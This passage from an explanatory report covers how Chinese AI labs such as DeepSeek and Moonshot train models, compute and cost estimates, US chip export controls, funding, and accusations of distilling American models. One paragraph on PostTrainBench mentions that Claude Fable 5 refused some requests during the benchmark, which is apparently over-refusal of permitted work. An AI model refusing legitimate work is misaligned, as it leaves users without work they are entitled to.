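In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The method works best when a program can do the scoring, for example by comparing a math answer with the correct one or running code against tests.

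DeepSeek saves compute by training with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods needed a second large network to estimate the model's expected score. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and uses the group's average score. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely.

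Essays and business reports can't be checked against an answer key, so DeepSeek writes marking criteria and has the model grade its own work, while also training it to grade better. This reduces the need for human graders, but the model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

Training a model on agent tasks requires *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual computers where the model can run commands. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of them at once. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million while training and testing K3. Agent tasks also vary greatly in length, so a system that waits for the slowest attempt leaves its chips idle much of the time. Z.ai's report *GLM-5* (2026) describes asynchronous algorithms that let the model learn continuously from long tasks.

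DeepSeek's scheduler can halt any job to free chips for a more urgent one. If the model restarted its unfinished answers, short answers would be more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to be brief even when brevity didn't improve its answers. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model produces it, so that it can resume interrupted answers.

DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then merges more than ten of them into one model by *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The final model writes its own answers, and at each token the training moves its probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. Moonshot did much the same with nine teacher models for K3. Both labs made their own teachers, whereas the American complaints about distillation concern copying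 from other companies' models.

### What outsiders can check

Other developers can test a published method by using it. The AliceAI team replaced the attention in its models of 5 to 15 billion parameters with KDA. Compared with the attention used in Qwen3-Next, KDA raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, by 5 points, and the team then adopted it. This is good evidence that KDA works, at least in models much smaller than K3.

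Anyone can also compare a description with the published model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counted K3's layers of each kind from its released configuration file and found nearly the same proportions as in an earlier Moonshot model with one fifty-eighth as many parameters. Chinese labs check each other's work in a similar way when they borrow it. K3 uses a form of compressed attention from DeepSeek-V2, and DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon, a procedure for updating parameters during training that Moonshot had adapted for large models.

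Moonshot's main claim about K3's efficiency is much harder to check. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), put the model's overall gain in "scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2 at about 2.5 times. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) explains that this means more improvement for the same training compute. The figure combines changes to the architecture, the training recipe and the data, and outsiders can copy the architecture but not the data.

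DeepSeek describes V4's training text as over 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other material. That description is also too vague to show whether the text included test questions or the outputs of American models. Publishing the weights doesn't solve this, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a model's training data from them.

### Estimating the compute

The standard estimate for pre-training is

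*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. When a model reads a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in total. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which matter little in short texts but a lot in long ones.

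DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about three times as much as V3. The table applies the same formula to other models whose developers have published both numbers, including Kimi K2 (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 is the only American model in the table and the only dense one, meaning all its parameters are active.

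| Model | Year | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | 2025 | 15 | 27 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
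| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K3 probably took more compute to train than V4-Pro. It has more than twice as many active parameters, though Moonshot's launch announcement gives no token count. If Moonshot trained K3 on only 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, K3 would have needed about as much compute as V4-Pro. With 33 trillion tokens, it would have needed 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

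OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these numbers for their best models, so outsiders estimate them from indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. By these estimates, Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as V4-Pro. Grok 4's figure includes a great deal of reinforcement learning, while the 6*ND* estimate for V4-Pro covers only pre-training. That difference can't explain the whole gap unless DeepSeek used vastly more compute for post-training than for pre-training.

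This gap doesn't mean that DeepSeek's methods are 50 times as efficient. Grok 4 and V4-Pro differ in ability, and V4-Pro came later, when every lab could reach a given level with less compute. Followers also save money because the leaders have already shown which approaches work. A fair test would compare an American and a Chinese model of equal ability from the same month, but the American figures are secret.

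DeepSeek's progress is clearer when its models are compared with each other. V4-Flash took about three-quarters of V3's estimated pre-training compute. In DeepSeek's own tests of the models before post-training, it still beat V3.2, a later version of V3, on 17 of 24 benchmarks. It did worse on some mathematics and coding tests, including BigCodeBench, where it scored 56.8 against V3.2's 63.9. V4-Flash was trained on about twice as many tokens as V3, so better architecture accounts for only part of the gain.

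### What a published training cost leaves out

The best-known figure for cheap Chinese AI is the US$5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers pre-training, an extension to longer texts, and post-training. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, but many people who repeated it omitted this caveat.

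The number is plausible for what it covers. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the chip's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its maximum in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Large training runs often reach such rates, so the reported hours fit the reported size of the model. At the same speed and price, V4-Pro's pre-training would have cost about $16 million.

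A lab uses compute on much more than its final training run. It trains many smaller models to compare designs, as the AliceAI team did with KDA, and discards most of them. Large runs also go wrong. While training V4, DeepSeek repeatedly saw the model's error rate jump, and going back to an earlier saved version helped only temporarily. DeepSeek found two fixes, one of which slows training by about 20% while it is switched on, but admits that it doesn't fully understand why either works. In its account of the problem, it doesn't report how much compute the failures used. Moonshot reported no such jumps during K2's pre-training.

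The 6*ND* estimate also misses the computing used in V4's post-training. Each specialist model needed its own reinforcement learning, and the sandboxes needed many ordinary computers. As reinforcement learning grows, the cost of pre-training becomes a worse guide to the cost of the whole model. DeepSeek later said that training R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, cost $294,000, but that figure covers only the work done on top of V3.

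V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million also excludes salaries and the purchase of hardware. It is based on rental prices, which cover a chip only while it is in use, whereas an owner pays for it all year. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3's pre-training. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, buying them would have cost $61 million, or 11 times the reported training cost. The fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the cost of a single American model's final training run. Many commentators in early 2025 misleadingly compared it with an American lab's annual budget.

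### Using AI to build AI

Several Chinese labs have published evidence that their models already help build AI. DeepSeek collected about 200 difficult tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 of them as a test. The tasks it collected included new features, bug fixes and work on the software that runs its chips. DeepSeek's V4-Pro solved 67% of the test tasks, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved one more task than V4-Pro.

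DeepSeek surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for coding in their daily work. 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model, and another 39% leaned towards yes. Respondents also complained that it made trivial mistakes and misread vague requests. Employees may favor their own company's product, but the survey shows that DeepSeek's staff routinely use AI agents to build AI.

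Moonshot claims that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's optimisation of *kernels*, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out an operation such as attention. Faster kernels reduce the computing time needed to train and run both the current model and its successor, so this is a real, if limited, case of AI helping to improve AI. In one example from Moonshot's technical report, K3 cut the running time of DeepSeek's sparse attention by 55.1%, according to genaiassembling. If that operation took up a tenth of a system's total running time, the cut would reduce the total by about 5.5%.

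Moonshot AI also reports results on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can improve a small language model through post-training. In Moonshot's own runs of all three models, K3 scored 36.6, behind Claude Fable 5 at 41.4 but slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6. Fable 5's score may again be too low, because Claude Opus 4.8 took over whenever Fable 5 refused a request. K3 came much closer to the leading American models on this test than it did at exploiting security flaws.

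K3 also designed a small chip in 48 hours, without human help, to run a tiny model built on K3's own architecture. The design worked in simulation, but it uses a basic manufacturing technology far behind today's and is far from a chip that could train a frontier model. In the same announcement, Moonshot describes K3's 120 or more rounds of revisions to a website about the chip industry as "recursive self-improvement", though they were ordinary editing.

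Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that other labs are also trying to do what Silicon Valley calls recursive self-improvement (RSI), although they don't use the term. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, announced in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new network architectures in two days. It also feeds records of agents using tools directly back into training. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. Qian argues that both labs are pursuing RSI because automating code and research is useful whatever a lab believes about AGI.

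This is a good reason to watch what labs do as well as what they announce, but the two numbers are weak evidence of progress. A hundred new architectures matter only if some of them still beat the best existing designs at full scale, and AI could write 80% of the code while people make the slow, difficult decisions about what to build. To show that RSI had begun, a lab would have to show that its AI shortens the time to the next improvement and that the one after that comes sooner still, which none of these results measures. They do show that Chinese labs have what RSI mainly requires, models that code well enough for the labs' own engineers to rely on them.

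### Whether scarcity forced the efficiency

Many commentators believe that American export controls forced Chinese labs to become efficient. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists the usual explanations for R1's low cost, including "engineering ingenuity" under the controls, the model's architecture, and its heavy use of reinforcement learning.

Some of the work does fit that explanation. DeepSeek worked hard to hide the delays caused by slow connections between chips, and it tested its method on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms from its first day, which few American labs would have reason to do. Qian argues that scarcity also affects which research looks attractive. If self-improvement through code depends on huge amounts of compute, Chinese researchers have an incentive to favour robots and learning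 from the physical world, where China's factories are an advantage.

But most of the basic methods are not specifically Chinese. Google researchers published a large MoE language model in 2017, five years before the chip controls. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, from August 2025, combine MoE, 4-bit expert weights and, in half the layers, a form of attention that takes less compute. In the V4 report, DeepSeek credits OpenAI for one of its two fixes for unstable training and cites Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, for the method it used to merge its specialists. American labs also have reason to save compute, because it lets them train a stronger model or serve more customers with the same chips.

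Scarcity therefore probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers worked on, and how hard, more than it produced a separate kind of AI. If it had made them unusually efficient overall, they should get more capable models than American labs do from the same amount of computation, but outsiders can't check this while the American companies keep their numbers secret. Chinese openness may also make the difference look larger than it is, because outsiders can't credit OpenAI or Anthropic for efficient methods they don't publish.

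Efficiency has not removed the need for scale. According to genaiassembling's summary of K3's technical report, Moonshot argues that developers of open models have neglected pre-training, and that these models will fall further behind the best closed ones unless they grow. K3 uses more than twice as many parameters per token as V4-Pro, and at $15 per million output tokens, it isn't priced as a discount product. After the launch, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough compute.

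## Chips, money and the dispute over copied model outputs

Two governments control how much compute a Chinese lab can get. Washington decides which advanced chips a Chinese company may buy, and Beijing decides which of those may enter the country. The American rules and Nvidia's sales are public, but much less is known about which chips trained which Chinese model, or how much Chinese labs have learned from the outputs of American models.

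### What the export controls forbid and allow

The rules mostly concern two generations of Nvidia chips. The older one, Hopper, includes the H100, the H200 and two weaker versions for China, the H800 and H20. The newer one, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and grants export licences.

- October 2022: BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the rule a year later in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also caught the H800.
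- November 2023: Exporters began to need a licence to supply the foreign branches of companies based in China, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance from May confirmed that this still applies.
- December 2025: President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy H200s, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
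- January 2026: BIS began to judge H200 applications case by case. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive, and buyers must keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- May 2026: Washington had cleared ten firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which cites Reuters.
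- July 2026: Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported.
- August 2026: ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
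- 16 November 2026: BIS extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

As of early December, Chinese companies can't legally buy Blackwell chips, and they can't get new H200s from Nvidia even though American law allows the sale. Nvidia hasn't explained why it stopped.

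The November rule could matter more than either restriction, because it covers data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if the chips will give companies based in China, or in 21 other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" at one site or across linked sites. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s, and reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence, so they can continue serving them until at least mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions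 on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion in those countries.

A Chinese lab can't avoid the rule by having another company train the model for it. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train its Seed language models.

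Beijing has also kept H200s out. Engadget reports that the cleared firms held off buying after guidance from the Chinese government, which wants them to use domestic chips and reportedly fears hidden weaknesses in the American ones. James says that ByteDance and Tencent could buy H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

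The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion. At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000. Kessler's testimony also makes large shipments before July unlikely. The 600,000 may describe orders or licences rather than shipments. Nvidia's figure deserves more weight because the company gave it to investors on an earnings call and could face legal penalties for misleading them.

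What a company can train depends heavily on how many chips it has. In DeepSeek's V3 run, each H800 performed about 340 trillion operations per second, and an H200 has about the same arithmetic speed. The table uses that rate to show how long two training runs would take, based on the earlier estimates of 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4-Pro's pre-training and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4.

| H200s | Where the number comes from | Time for V4-Pro's pre-training | Time for Grok 4's training |
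|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Threshold in the November rule | 15 months | 62 years |
| 10,000 | Reported deliveries to one large company | 33 days | Nearly 5 years |
| 75,000 | Reported limit of one company's licence | 4 days | 7 to 8 months |

The last row is optimistic because large clusters usually lose some speed. A company with 10,000 H200s could still train another V4-Pro, but it would need roughly its full licensed allowance to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. The November threshold allows experiments, fine-tuning and serving customers, but rules out most large training runs.

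### What the labs train on

The best recent account of Chinese labs' hardware is *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the Asia Society's report on the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese practitioners repeatedly told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones, and one called them "less than H100". Graylin concludes that frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class hardware, which the labs get through partners abroad. Triolo writes that Moonshot has "allegedly" used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, and that Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips.

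These are informed reports from people who were there, but their sources are unnamed and they include no chip counts. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, made a similar claim at a hearing on 3 December, citing reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He presented no new evidence in that statement.

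Renting chips abroad is different from smuggling them, which is illegal. BIS issued the November rule to stop companies from getting round its existing controls through remote use, so a lab that rented Blackwells in Malaysia before then hadn't necessarily broken the law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the senators he believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Blackwell B300s were found in a data centre used by China Telecom. This evidence doesn't show that any particular lab trained a model on smuggled chips.

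DeepSeek hasn't said which chips it used to train V4-Pro. It tested the model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but a model can be trained on one company's chips and run on another's. In February, two months before V4's release, Reuters quoted an unnamed senior US official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips inside China, where their presence would have breached US export controls. The official had access to intelligence but also had a policy to defend, and didn't say publicly what the claim was based on. Chinese media later reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors about the company's reliance on Nvidia. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript of his remarks.

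The claims about individual labs therefore differ a lot in quality.

| Claim | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's technical report | Company claim, consistent with the model's size |
| DeepSeek trained its next main model on Blackwells in China | US official quoted by Reuters | Anonymous report |
| Moonshot used Blackwells in Southeast Asia | Graylin and colleagues | Allegation without a named source |
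| Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips | Graylin and colleagues | Expert report without a named source |
| Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in one quarter | Nvidia's earnings call | Company record, made under securities law |
| Few H200s had reached China by July | Kessler's testimony to Congress | Official record |

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it showed at the conference, joins up to 8,192 Ascend chips through fast links and shared memory addresses, so that software can treat them almost as one computer. Triolo thinks this would suit mixture-of-experts models, which need chips to exchange data constantly. Graylin notes that it helps less with the cost of serving customers, because each answer still takes more chips and electricity than it would on better hardware.

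The full system was not due until the last quarter of 2026, and Triolo expects Huawei, state-backed clouds and telecom companies to get it first. He thinks Moonshot will keep its main pre-training on Nvidia as long as it can get thousands of Blackwells. Nvidia's chips are individually faster, and its programming system, CUDA, is mature and familiar to researchers. Moonshot and Alibaba would more likely start by moving smaller jobs to Huawei, such as answering users' requests and some reinforcement learning. They would shift pre-training once the new system had proved reliable, or if Nvidia chips became too hard to get.

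That second condition may now hold. Nvidia told data centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that cloud providers who had planned to sell to Chinese customers were largely finding other buyers, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. While demand exceeds supply, Chinese labs will find it hard to win back capacity that goes to other customers.

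Even an expert quoted in a Communist Party newspaper concedes that this will hurt Chinese companies. In the Global Times article *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute says existing H20s and H200s could sustain the companies' current operations for 6 to 12 months. He expects more trouble when they need bigger clusters for their next flagship models, because thousands of chips must then work together reliably for months. His estimate is a judgement without published calculations, but it conflicts with the newspaper's usual claim that pressure from Washington only speeds up Chinese progress.

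Whether the controls work depends on what they are for. Graylin believes that they burden Chinese labs, for example by taking up engineers' time adapting models to domestic chips, and that no frontier lab has fully got around them. He also thinks Chinese labs have now organised their work around scarcity, so further tightening will achieve less. Supporters of the controls can answer that scarcity was always the aim. Graylin cites congressional projections that China will not make an equivalent of Nvidia's H200 until 2028. Nvidia began shipping that chip in 2024, so the controls would have preserved a hardware lead of about four years, far longer than the half-year by which Chinese models trail American ones.

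### Money

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* (Jiang and Chen) reports that it then raised about 50 billion yuan (US$7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 400 billion, and cites an unnamed source who says Liang himself put in about 20 billion. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) names Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state AI investment fund among the other backers. DeepSeek suspended a second round in July, partly because Liang was frustrated that his remarks to investors had leaked. Its reported total had reached 100 billion yuan by late 2026, which means it raised about another 50 billion after the first round.

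Z.ai and MiniMax instead raised money from the public, each taking in roughly US$0.6 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By the time DeepSeek closed its first round, Z.ai had a market value of US$95 billion and MiniMax US$17.7 billion. A high share price makes it much easier to raise more cash, and Z.ai raised another US$5 billion in September.

American companies are spending far more. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five large technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would spend 75% more in 2026, or at least $700 billion. Most of that money is American, and it is largely for data centres. DeepSeek's entire reported funding, about $15 billion, would cover about eight days of spending at the 2026 rate. ByteDance is a fairer comparison because it is also a large, profitable company. It reportedly plans to spend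 up to $70 billion over three years, or up to about $23 billion a year, which is about a sixth of the 2026 average for the five companies.

These comparisons exaggerate the gap in AI research. The big American companies also build data centres for cloud customers, advertising and search, and they rent some of that capacity to other labs. DeepSeek has no comparable business to support. But Chinese labs are still at a disadvantage, despite the cheap training runs in their technical reports, because a lab with 50 times the money can try many more ideas.

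For the richest Chinese labs, chips have probably been harder to get than money. At $30,000 each, 75,000 H200s would cost $2.25 billion, less than a third of DeepSeek's first funding round. Z.ai and MiniMax had far less cash in early 2026 and couldn't have afforded that many. Graylin reports that text models bring in little revenue inside China and that the labs' growth now comes mainly from abroad.

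### How distillation works

Some Americans argue that Chinese labs make up for their lack of chips by copying. The accusation concerns distillation, a standard technique that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described at Google in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A large "teacher" model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a "student" model learns to give similar probabilities. For each token, training reduces

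*L* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a possible token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is then about 0.18, and it falls to zero as the student comes to agree with the teacher. The student learns more from this than from the correct word alone, because it also learns which wrong words were nearly right.

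A company's customers usually see only the text its model produces, not the full set of probabilities behind it. Someone who wants to distil a rival's model must therefore collect many of its answers and train the student model on them, as with any other text. The answers are most useful when they show intermediate steps, such as a worked solution or a series of commands that fixes a program.

Most distillation is legitimate. Companies use it to turn their own large models into small, cheap ones, and DeepSeek used it to merge V4's specialists into one model. DeepSeek also published small versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's answers, and it allows others to distil R1. The dispute arises because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and neither company offers its services in China. A lab that used outputs this way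 would have broken a contract. It is less clear whether it would also have stolen anything, since the developer still has its model and the weights never leave its servers.

### The accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, when it told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI described activity it had seen on its service but didn't publish a count of the exchanges or the records behind the charge.

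In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's requests allegedly targeted reasoning and used Claude to grade answers. DeepSeek's V4 report describes using its own model for grading. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted coding and the use of software tools, according to Anthropic.

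Anthropic said it had identified the labs from network addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from other companies. It didn't release the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the totals. They also can't tell how many of the exchanges ended up in training data. Labs routinely test each other's products, and 150,000 requests could include a good deal of testing, though Anthropic said the patterns differed from normal use.

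The US government made the same accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The memo officially records what the government believes, but it included no data the public could use to test the claim. All three accusers also have something to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the accused firms, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for the chip controls it already supported, reasoning that copying makes Chinese progress look more independent of American technology than it is.

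### The replies

DeepSeek gave its most careful answer in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It said that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its model might have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately including such material in the last stage of pre-training. Accidental exposure is plausible because AI-written text is now common on the web, and it would explain why some models occasionally claim to be ChatGPT. The paper doesn't address Anthropic's later claim that DeepSeek requested model outputs itself. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't immediately respond when news agencies asked about Anthropic's accusation.

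The Chinese government rejected the White House's charge as groundless. It published no counter-evidence, and proving that companies had not done something would have been hard.

Some Chinese engineers resent the accusation because it dismisses their own work. In *Topology of "China AI"*, afraw interviewed an engineer, identified only as H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. H says Americans have two main misconceptions about Chinese AI, one of which is that "all Chinese innovation relies on theft". He says engineers jokingly call this belief "American Copeism", a way for Americans to cope with being challenged. H argues that the belief also hurts Americans, who miss useful methods because they assume there is nothing to learn.

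H was answering a general charge of theft in 2025, so his remarks can't settle whether three particular labs broke Anthropic's terms. He is right that the charge is too broad. He is also not blindly patriotic, since he says in the same interview that Chinese observers overrate DeepSeek's success and underestimate OpenAI's talent.

Other critics accuse the American labs of hypocrisy, because the labs trained their own models on books and websites without asking the authors. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The comparison weakens the American labs' moral complaint, but it doesn't change how much the Chinese models benefited from American ones.

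### How much copying could explain

The alleged exchanges would contain far less text than Chinese labs use for pre-training. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, or about one for every 110,000 in V4-Pro's pre-training. On the same assumption, MiniMax would have collected 26 billion tokens and Moonshot about 7 billion. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, over 2,000 times as many. Even if the exchanges were ten times longer, they couldn't have supplied most of the models' general knowledge.

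But a small amount of good data can greatly improve a model in post-training. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions based on R1's outputs, and the model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen base model of the same size, that model solved 47.0%. Distillation therefore took less compute and produced better results at that scale. The volumes alleged against Moonshot and MiniMax are well above 800,000. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 could also have been useful, especially if the lab used Claude's grades to help train a grading model.

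The Qwen experiment also shows a limit of copying, since the student model had already learned a great deal of mathematics in Alibaba's pre-training. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, reports a starker limit in weaker open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but closer tests showed that they had picked up its confident style and improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. The paper concludes that a better base model would help more than further imitation. Base models are much stronger now, so today's students can probably learn more from a teacher's answers, but someone still has to pay to train the base model.

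The available evidence doesn't suggest that access to Claude separated the stronger Chinese labs from the weaker ones. If copying explained most of the labs' success, one would expect the heaviest copiers to have the best models. Anthropic attributed almost 80% of the exchanges to MiniMax and under 1% to DeepSeek, and it didn't name Z.ai in that announcement. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4-Pro in the British hacking tests, and models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Xiaomi held the top places among open-weight models in September. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic may have missed some campaigns and the labs could also have trained on outputs from other American companies' models.

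Some of the Chinese labs' work can't come from distillation, because a model's answers don't reveal how to compress attention, balance the load between experts or keep a large training run stable. Distillation is a much better explanation for progress in coding and tool use, where a student model can learn exactly what to do from a strong model's record of a finished task. It may have saved the labs a few months of work there, which is a large part of a half-year lag.

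The best public test of distillation's importance would be whether Chinese labs fall further behind when the copying stops. American companies tightened their defences during 2026, and some estimates of the lag have since risen to as much as nine months, as expected if distillation had been important. But new limits on chips for Chinese labs in the autumn and unusually fast improvement in American models could also explain the increase. A lab could measure the effect directly by training the same model with and without the disputed data, but only the accused companies know whether they have that data.

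## What Chinese lab leaders say about the race, AGI and risk

The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all say they want to build AGI, and Chinese lab leaders usually say they trail the American labs because they lack compute. They say far less about danger, although Z.ai's founder has promised to spend heavily on safety. The audience for each statement matters because founders have different reasons to exaggerate to investors, staff, officials and the public.

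### Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors

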